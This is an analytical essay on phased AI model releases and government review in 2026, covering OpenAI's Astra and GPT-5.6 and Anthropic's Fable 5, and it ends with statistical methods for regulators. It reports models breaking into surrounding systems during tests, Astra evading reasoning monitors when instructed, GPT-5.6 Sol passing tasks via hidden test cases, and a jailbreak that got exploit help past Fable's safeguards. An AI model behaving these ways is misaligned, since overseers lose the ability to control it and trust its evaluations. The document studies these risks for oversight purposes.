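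OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In one assessment, the model found a way to run commands on a computer whose browser had only opened a file.

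OpenAI released Astra two days later. Selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI held back the most advanced hacking capabilities for longer. A small group of testers got those first, and other defenders were to get them through its Daybreak Blue programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that the days-long wait for the model annoyed customers and that Altman apologised for it.

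The first phase could not have given defenders much of a head start. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, so a few days would have been enough to find problems but not to fix them. However, defenders had already spent months working with other strong models, and OpenAI relied more on its safeguards than on a head start to justify the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

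OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share that got through by about four-fifths. Classifiers and account monitoring should catch some of the rest. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, but it did not estimate how often.

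OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break into surrounding systems when given a nearly impossible task, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had done. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens the case for release somewhat, because OpenAI was relying on such monitors as a second line of defence, though they matter less if the model rarely attempts a break-in.

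The US government reviewed Astra before the release under a voluntary agreement whose terms are not public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the process had gone well but declined to describe how it worked. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the government could have delayed the release, or what result would have made it want to.

### What the December tests add

Outside evaluators disagreed about how dangerous Astra was. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular concluded that the model could threaten real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On that evidence, OpenAI's Critical rating might have looked too high.

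Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, published on 1 December, support the rating. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those prices will not deter many attackers, so preventing misuse depends on the safeguards and the vetting.

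The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests, so the results show what Astra can do but not what an ordinary customer can get it to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into, but the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to dismiss.

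OpenAI was therefore right to treat Astra as more dangerous than its earlier models and to restrict its advanced hacking capabilities. Whether it was right to open the rest to paying customers so quickly depends on how well the safeguards stop people determined to get past them. Repeating the test with the safeguards on and skilled people trying to jailbreak the model would come much closer to answering that. The current results apply most directly to anyone who obtains a version with fewer safeguards, including an outsider using a vetted customer's account.

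## Phases set by governments: Ernie Bot in 2023, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Most developers in the earlier rollouts decided for themselves when to admit more people, but in 2023 the Chinese company Baidu needed official clearance to open its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public. In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases within two weeks. It barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after launch, and it had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

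### Ernie Bot's clearance

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. Members of the public needed an invitation code, and many joined a waitlist. The Chinese government was then writing its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. They required any company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Baidu received clearance and opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, and several rivals opened chatbots at the same time.

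The Interim Measures are the best public guide to what the review examined. They mostly concern what a chatbot tells people and how its provider handles data. They ban pornography, false information, promotion of terrorism and calls to overthrow the socialist system. Providers must obtain training data lawfully, protect personal information and prevent discrimination. The rules do not require testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer or build a weapon, and they do not cover models that a company uses but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

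Neither Baidu nor the regulator published the assessment, so it is unclear whether it drew on the more than five months of use by invited people. The rules took effect about two weeks before the opening, so they are a more likely explanation for its timing than any discovery about the model.

### The executive order of 2 June

American officials were worried about hacking. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities.

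A developer that took part would first ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide using classified tests. The developer would then give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to any other outside partner. Next, trusted partners chosen jointly by the developer and the government would get early access, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The order does not specify how long this partner phase should last or what would end it.

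The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a draft from May, which had allowed the government 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The 30 days in the final version come before the partners' phase, so a developer that follows every step could wait considerably longer than 30 days before public release. Some press reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, treated the 30 days as the wait before public release.

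The order also rules out reading its section on model releases as authority to require a licence or pre-release approval. In June, therefore, the process was still unfinished and the order gave officials no power to stop a launch, so they relied on other means.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
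| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations; OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 became generally available |

### Fable 5, from launch to withdrawal

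Within three days of the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The researchers got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit the flaw.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern on Friday 12 June (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, though officials had told the company about the jailbreak. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

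The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its older models available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that checking logins might not be enough for companies that had built the models into their own software, because a foreign employee could reach Fable 5 through a sales tool or coding program without opening an Anthropic account.

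Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, not to get a fault repaired, so they were a poor fit for a danger that came from a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian hospital lost the model. The government probably chose export controls because it could apply them within days. The Commerce Department also applied them to Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards and Mythos was available only to partners Anthropic had vetted.

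Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests probably came before 12 June, which would mean Commerce used its legal powers only after persuasion had failed.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it was the less protected model. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. This order makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who was using the models, since these organisations were known and anyone could sign up for Fable. Project Glasswing partners outside the United States had to keep waiting, even those that ran critical infrastructure.

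### The classifier that preceded Fable's return

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the repair by working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic wrote, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 resists others. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a false positive rate from before or after the change, so users could not judge how large the increase was.

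Some of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in this margin gives the user something that was probably safe anyway. A jailbreak that gives access to a particular harmful ability is more serious, and a universal jailbreak, which gives access to a whole class of them, is the most serious. Anthropic placed the Amazon technique near the harmless end of this range and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

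As evidence, Anthropic reported that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept little from attackers, since they could have used another model. The repair would also have done little to reduce this risk, because when the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could already find those vulnerabilities.

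Still, officials could reasonably have worried about what the technique might lead to. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models matched what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, but Fable 5 was far more capable, and someone who kept developing the method might have got more from it. It would have taken time to find out whether more bypasses would follow. This concern supports a short suspension while Anthropic and the government investigated, but the argument would be much stronger if the government had published evidence that the technique could be extended.

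CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that were in place when its own department issued the order. But CAISI's results are not public, so this rests on Anthropic's summary. Techopedia credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, while Anthropic's post gives the figure without naming who measured it.

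### What Anthropic promised

When Fable returned, Anthropic announced that it would give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would work beside the testers. Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, provide computing power and staff for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

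These promises are useful, but Anthropic didn't say how many days of early access it would give or what it would do if the testers objected to a release. Anthropic also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic was drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

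- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

A scale of this kind could have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether a bypass justified withdrawing a product. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first two criteria. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that treats such cases as minor, though that does not make the criteria bad. The draft did not give the score at which a developer should suspend a model, which was the question in dispute.

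It is unclear which of these steps persuaded the government. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the end of the controls and wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could refer to the classifier, the promises of access or both. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle, because it was preparing to go public and investors would dislike a product that the government could switch off.

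### GPT-5.6 and its 20 companies

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it began a preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to release the model in steps, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the release to start with only about 20 companies. The limit applied to all three versions, from the powerful Sol to Luna, the cheapest.

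OpenAI described this more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which need not mean the government approved them. But Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the names individually.

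It is also doubtful that the preview was fully voluntary. Techopedia reports second-hand that Lutnick called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. Even without such a call, OpenAI had to take a request from the Commerce Department seriously, because the department had forced an Anthropic model off the market two weeks earlier. This was true even though the executive order could not be used to require approval and its voluntary process would not be ready until August.

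*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisation they were. This makes it impossible to judge whether the preview served one of the main purposes of such a phase, giving defenders a head start. It could have given them a small one if the 20 partners included electricity companies and makers of widely used software. If the partners were mostly OpenAI's large commercial customers, it gave those customers an advantage over their competitors. Even a well-chosen group would have had only 13 days before the public launch, slightly less than the average time it took to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

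Some users got the model earlier. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, head of the software company MagicPath, as saying he had been testing it "for months". Theo Browne, who runs a chatbot service, wrote of the time "when we lost access to 5.6". OpenAI seems to have run an earlier trial with testers it chose itself, and at least some of them lost access before the public launch. The government's phase may therefore have temporarily reduced the number of outside testers.

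### What the preview was meant to test

OpenAI had built safeguards around GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks every conversation for signs of biological, chemical or computer attacks. In Sol and the middle version, Terra, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it generates a reply and can pause the reply while a separate reasoning model determines whether to release it. OpenAI can also review a user's other conversations after suspicious requests.

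Before the preview, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks with automated red teaming that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a type of AI chip. Human experts also tested the model and were to continue during the preview.

OpenAI expected its safeguards to block or delay some legitimate security work, because defenders and attackers often begin with similar requests. It instead used the partners to learn whether ordinary users could still work normally. This was a sensible question for a preview, since ordinary users are well placed to notice such blocks, as the blind testers of GPT-4's image input had been. Twenty companies might make enough requests to expose the common false positives, but they would probably miss many that affect students, small businesses or independent researchers.

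The partners' answer is not public. In their published comments, they mostly praised the model's coding and computer use, and Axios noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees. OpenAI promised in its preview post to use feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays, but as far as is known, it has not released figures for how often these occurred or how much they fell.

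### What government testing found

The government's findings are also unclear. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that CAISI ran the review and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took part. Under the June order, Commerce has only an advisory role in designing the process and the NSA decides which models it covers, so the review did not test the arrangement Trump had ordered.

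Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). They might have included tighter classifiers or changes to the model itself, or concerned only the schedule and the list of partners. It's also unclear whether OpenAI was fixing faults that government testers had found or responding to general concerns. Altman did call the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*), which suggests real testing took place, though he had reason to be polite while OpenAI was waiting for approval.

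Two nonprofit testers found out more about the model's faults, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* summarises their results. METR, which estimates how long a task a model can handle alone, could not produce a reliable score because Sol so often reached correct answers by shortcuts, such as finding hidden test cases. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if the shortcuts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. SecureBio tested a version without safeguards and recorded its highest scores yet on several expert-level biology tests. Sol scored 68.3% on one of them, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5.

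Both findings are relevant to whether the model was safe to release, but the June order defines covered models only by their hacking ability. CAISI may have considered biology and cheating anyway. Nobody outside the review knows whether CAISI also noticed Sol's tendency to break into surrounding systems, which OpenAI later measured, or what it would have recommended if it had.

Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites an Axios interview with a person familiar with the process, who said Commerce approved the wider release after further testing. OpenAI extended the preview globally just before the launch on 9 July. The stated trigger for the wider release was therefore the government's approval. OpenAI had written on 26 June that officials supported its plans unless the additional testing raised concerns, but neither OpenAI nor the government published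 what would count as a concern. The approval thus gives other developers little idea of what they would need to do to get one.

### The objections and the government's case

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said the export order met none of these conditions. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. This is a strong point, because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. After the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

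OpenAI objected more to the delay. It wrote that government-controlled access should not become "the long-term default", because such access kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release, and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Altman wanted that process to be "understandable, fair and quick". OpenAI's point about defenders is reasonable, but it applies to any preview, including the one OpenAI later chose for GPT-6 Astra.

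The government never explained its case in detail. Its stated reason for acting against Anthropic was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. In the June order, Trump argued that advanced AI raised new national security concerns, and said the administration would address them by working with companies, not through "overly burdensome regulation". Officials could also have pointed out that Anthropic had spent two months describing Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. Kahn reports that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus did make this argument. Girnus said a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect that "eventually a government takes you at your word".

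Letting a government act early can be reasonable. A mistaken suspension does less lasting damage than a successful attack on a hospital or a bank, because Anthropic hosted Fable 5 and could restore it within a day, while nobody can undo an attack. But this reasoning would justify suspending almost any capable model on almost any report, so the government also needs to show that the danger is real and that suspension reduces it. It published nothing that showed either of these things about Fable 5.

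Some people suspected a political motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on using them for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell whether the export order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the whole explanation, but they do not rule it out, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its own.

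### A framework that stayed private

The administration finished the process required by the June order by the 1 August deadline. Days later, on the day officials were due to brief them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document. Companies that had not been invited would have to decide whether to take part in the review without being able to read about it.

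*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Detailed hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer might train its model to pass them, so there are good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. The length of each phase and the conditions for moving to the next are not sensitive in this way, and publishing them would have answered much of the criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI had made in June.

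### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House later listed as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called the two-page accord morally binding but it created no new regulatory requirements. The vice president presented it as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

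The accord has four layers. A company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into systems on their own. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The concern about break-ins followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models being tested had reached other organisations' systems.

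The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to have" a board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

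None of the four layers provides for phases. A company could follow all of them and still release a new model to everyone on the first day, because the accord does not require a preview, a period of government access, or a wait for the auditor's assessment. A board could impose such a condition itself. Only the June order provides for government access before release and early use by trusted partners, and its framework is also voluntary.

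## What the record implies for phases run by a regulator

A regulator designing a phase can compare fifteen earlier rollouts. In the table, a dash means that no clear answer is public.

| Rollout | Restricted phase | Main problem reported from it | Main problem reported only afterwards | Stated trigger for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Four research partners with the full model; nine months | Consistent extremist propaganda after further training | – | No strong evidence of misuse |
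| GPT-3, 2020–21 | Tens of thousands of developers; 17 months | Medical spam, racist role-play | – | Progress with safeguards |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | 400 people, rising to 1.5 million; six months | Biased images of people | Bias still strong for words like "CEO" | Progress with safeguards |
| Ernie Bot, 2023 | Invited users; over five months | – | – | Official clearance |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | A million testers within weeks; three months | Hostile or lovesick replies in long chats | – | Strong adoption and feedback |
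| GPT-4 image input, 2023 | Over 1,000 developers, up to 16,000 blind testers; seven months | Confident false descriptions | – | New safeguards, for example on faces |
| Voice Engine, from 2023 | About ten developers, later approved customers; continuing | – | Not yet open | None |
| GPT-4o's voice, 2024 | Over 100 red teamers, then a small alpha; about seven months | Imitation of the user's voice | – | An unpublished "safety and reliability bar" |
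| Sora, 2024 | Red teamers and over 300 artists; at least nine months | Indirect requests that got past filters | More sign-ups than OpenAI could handle | Time for society to adapt |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A small share of users; length unknown | – | Flattery | Good ratings in the trial |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 | 1,000 subscribers, then 10,000 and more; three months | – | A weakness in the extension itself | Fewer successful staged attacks |
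| Sora 2, 2025 | Invited users; one month | Fake videos of real people | – | None |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5, 2026 | About 50 organisations, then 200; two months | More flaws than people could repair | A way around Fable's safeguards | Stronger safeguards against hacking |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | About 20 companies; 13 days | – | A tendency to break into surrounding systems | Government approval |
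| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Selected organisations; days | – | Break-ins to a hardened test network in every finished run | Safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient |

Six of the fifteen restricted phases produced no publicly reported problem. A problem emerged later in four of those six rollouts, compared with three of the other nine. Fifteen cases are too few for a statistical claim, and choosing one "main" problem for each takes some judgement. Still, a restricted phase with no reported problems is evidently weak evidence that a model is safe. The six include both rollouts in which a government decided when the public got access, Ernie Bot and GPT-5.6.

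The length of a phase seems to matter less than who takes part. Bing Chat's testers exposed its worst fault in about a week, while OpenAI has published no comparable finding from three years of Voice Engine. Red teamers found ways past Sora's filters, and blind people noticed when GPT-4 invented items on a menu, but each group would probably have missed the problem the other found.

### What a quiet phase can rule out

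Suppose people use a model n times, each use has the same chance p of causing a particular harm, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the harm rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For example, if 3,000 uses cause no harm, the true rate of harm is probably below one in 1,000.

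DALL-E 2's users had made 3 million images by 18 May 2022. If one image in a million caused some serious harm, there would be about a 5% chance of no such harm in 3 million images. A harm that rare would therefore probably have occurred at least once during the preview, but OpenAI would also have had to notice it. If reviewers catch only a share d of the harms in n images and detect none, the 95% upper limit on the true rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). With a catch rate of 10%, the true rate could be as high as one in 100,000 even if reviewers found no harm in 3 million images. At the 2 million images a day that OpenAI reported in September, that could mean 20 cases a day.

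When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, and how many people took part and for how long.

A regulator also has to decide what to count. A fault in the model can appear on any request, so 20 companies that make a million requests between them may give it a reasonable test. But the intention to misuse a model belongs to the customer, and for that purpose n is only 20. If none of GPT-5.6's partners misused it, the upper limit is

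1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

Even if officials had chosen the partners at random, up to about one in seven similar customers could have misused the model. But the government reportedly approved each partner, so the result applies only to companies that would pass the same vetting.

Requests from one person also tend to resemble each other, so they are less informative than requests from different people. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per person and ρ measures how similar one person's requests are, from 0 to 1. Sora's 300 artists made roughly 1,700 requests each. If ρ were 0.1, those 500,000 requests would be as informative as about 3,000 independent ones. The true value of ρ is unknown, but the example shows why a large number of requests can give a false sense of security.

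When a phase does find harm, the regulator needs to multiply the rate by the volume it expects after release. Jang's figures for DALL-E 2 put confirmed violations at no more than about 0.015% of downloaded or shared images. If the same rate had applied to all images in September, the result would have been

2,000,000 × 0.015% = 300 a day.

If reviewers had caught only a tenth of the violations, the true number would have been 3,000 a day.

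Comparing rates between phases is risky too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that doctors find more side effects in patients they watch closely. A developer can watch 400 testers more closely than a million customers, so the number of violations it finds per image may fall after an expansion only because it is checking less closely. A regulator could avoid this by having reviewers check a random sample of the same size every week.

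The rule of three also gives a reason to expand in moderate steps. After n uses with no recorded harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next phase ten times the size should produce at most about 30 cases of harm, assuming the new users resemble the old ones and reviewers catch every case. A next phase a thousand times the size could produce 3,000.

### Forecasting from near misses

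Testers can learn more from a small test by using its results to predict rare failures. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it if someone asks 1,000 times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that each prompt in a small set would get a harmful answer, which they call the prompt's "elicitation probability". They used the highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

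Their method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest score in a set of prompts rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small set and extended it to the size of a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In tests that included smaller starting sets, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, and 34% were too low.

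An error of up to tenfold is large when a release depends on the result, but the method is much better than treating zero harmful answers as zero risk. A regulator could use it without admitting more people to the phase. It would need to run the same prompt many times or get the developer to share the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. Using the probabilities requires much less computation.

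The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as those the public will send, and that attackers don't adapt when a prompt fails. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can help with the first assumption, though not with changes over time. Forecasting therefore makes up for a small number of requests, but not for a badly chosen group of testers.

### Harms that phases tend to miss

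Some harms are rare because few users are vulnerable to them. About 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a pilot with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 50% chance of including none of them.

Other harms take longer to appear than a phase lasts. People may come to depend on a chatbot over months, and a 13-day preview can't show this, however many people take part. The drug safety paper lists short follow-up, small samples and rules that exclude some kinds of patient among the reasons a trial may record no side effects. A preview for a few vetted companies has all three weaknesses. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that there was no standard length for a staged release.

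In other cases the victims aren't users. Someone fooled by a fake video on another website will not appear in the developer's records, and the person who made the video may be satisfied with it. A regulator can ask the public for complaints, but Solaiman points out that outsiders may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular system.

Some harms also come from scale itself. One fake recording deceives a few people, but millions of them may make everyone doubt real recordings. A small preview can't produce that effect. Mythos Preview is a partial exception because, although it was small compared with a public release, it was large relative to the number of people who had to deal with its results. About 50 organisations and Anthropic's own scans were enough to overwhelm the volunteers who repair open-source software.

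A regulator therefore needs to keep collecting evidence after general availability. Drug regulators divide the number of reported side effects by an estimate of how many patients took the drug. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* treats this rate as a rough guide, because many side effects go unreported and publicity or lawsuits can bring in extra reports. An AI regulator could get an exact count of use instead of an estimate, because a developer that hosts its model knows how often people use it and could be made to disclose the number.

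### What a regulator should require

Whoever runs a phase should announce beforehand what would end it. Most of the triggers in the table were judgements that outsiders could not check, such as "progress with safeguards". A regulator could instead require testers to review 30,000 randomly chosen uses and find no serious harm, which would put the rate below about one in 10,000. The regulator should also say what happens if testers find a serious harm. But people can set thresholds only for harms they have thought of, and Microsoft would not have set one for its chatbot declaring love to users. A developer may also train its model to pass the test without making it safer. So meeting the conditions should be necessary for release but not always sufficient. If an unexpected problem appears, the regulator could extend the phase once, provided it publishes its reasons.

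The participants should include hostile testers and ordinary users as well as friendly partners. About 300 people chosen at random give a 95% chance of including at least one member of any given group that makes up 1% of the population. When the phase exists to keep a dangerous model away from strangers, the regulator can still largely do that by giving people different versions. Ordinary users would get the version with safeguards, which they will eventually receive anyway, and paid attackers could try to break those safeguards on isolated systems. Partners used Mythos Preview for two months but could not have found the bypass in Fable 5, because their version did not have the faulty safeguards. Paid attackers still won't behave exactly like criminals, who may have more time and a stronger motive.

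Publishing the findings matters most when the public cannot observe the phase directly. Tech Policy Press criticised the June executive order for putting the main decisions about powerful models inside a classified process. It noted that the government approves drugs and assesses vehicle safety using some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can later review.

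Full disclosure can give attackers useful technical details, and a company that must publish every fault has a reason to look less hard for them. A regulator could deal with the first problem by delaying the release of technical details while publishing the number of faults, the number of uses checked and the rate of false positives. To deal with the second, it would have to set how much testing the company does, so that the company could not report fewer faults by testing less.

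Every participant's access also needs protection. Suppose 20 partners each give 50 employees an account, and each account has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking during the phase. The chance that at least one leaks is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Strict security rules would reduce the risk, but they could also exclude the organisations that most need help. The June order, published in the Federal Register, lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Few of them could meet the same requirements as a large bank. The government could pay for secure access, or larger suppliers could use the model on behalf of these smaller organisations.

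A regulator should also keep each step reversible where it can. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a gradual release that starts with a hosted model and a few selected companies, so that the developer can update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. In that approach, the developer publishes the model's weights, which cannot be undone, only after a period of hosted access and only if it is confident that the model poses minimal risk to society at large. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than $200 of computing.

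The power to withdraw a model can cause harm. When Anthropic had to shut off Fable 5, businesses that depended on it had no warning. A regulator may also use this power too readily, or against a company it dislikes. These risks are better reasons to limit the power than to give it up. For example, the regulator could be required to explain each suspension in writing and set a date on which it lapses. Where possible, an older model should stay available during a suspension, as Anthropic's did in June.

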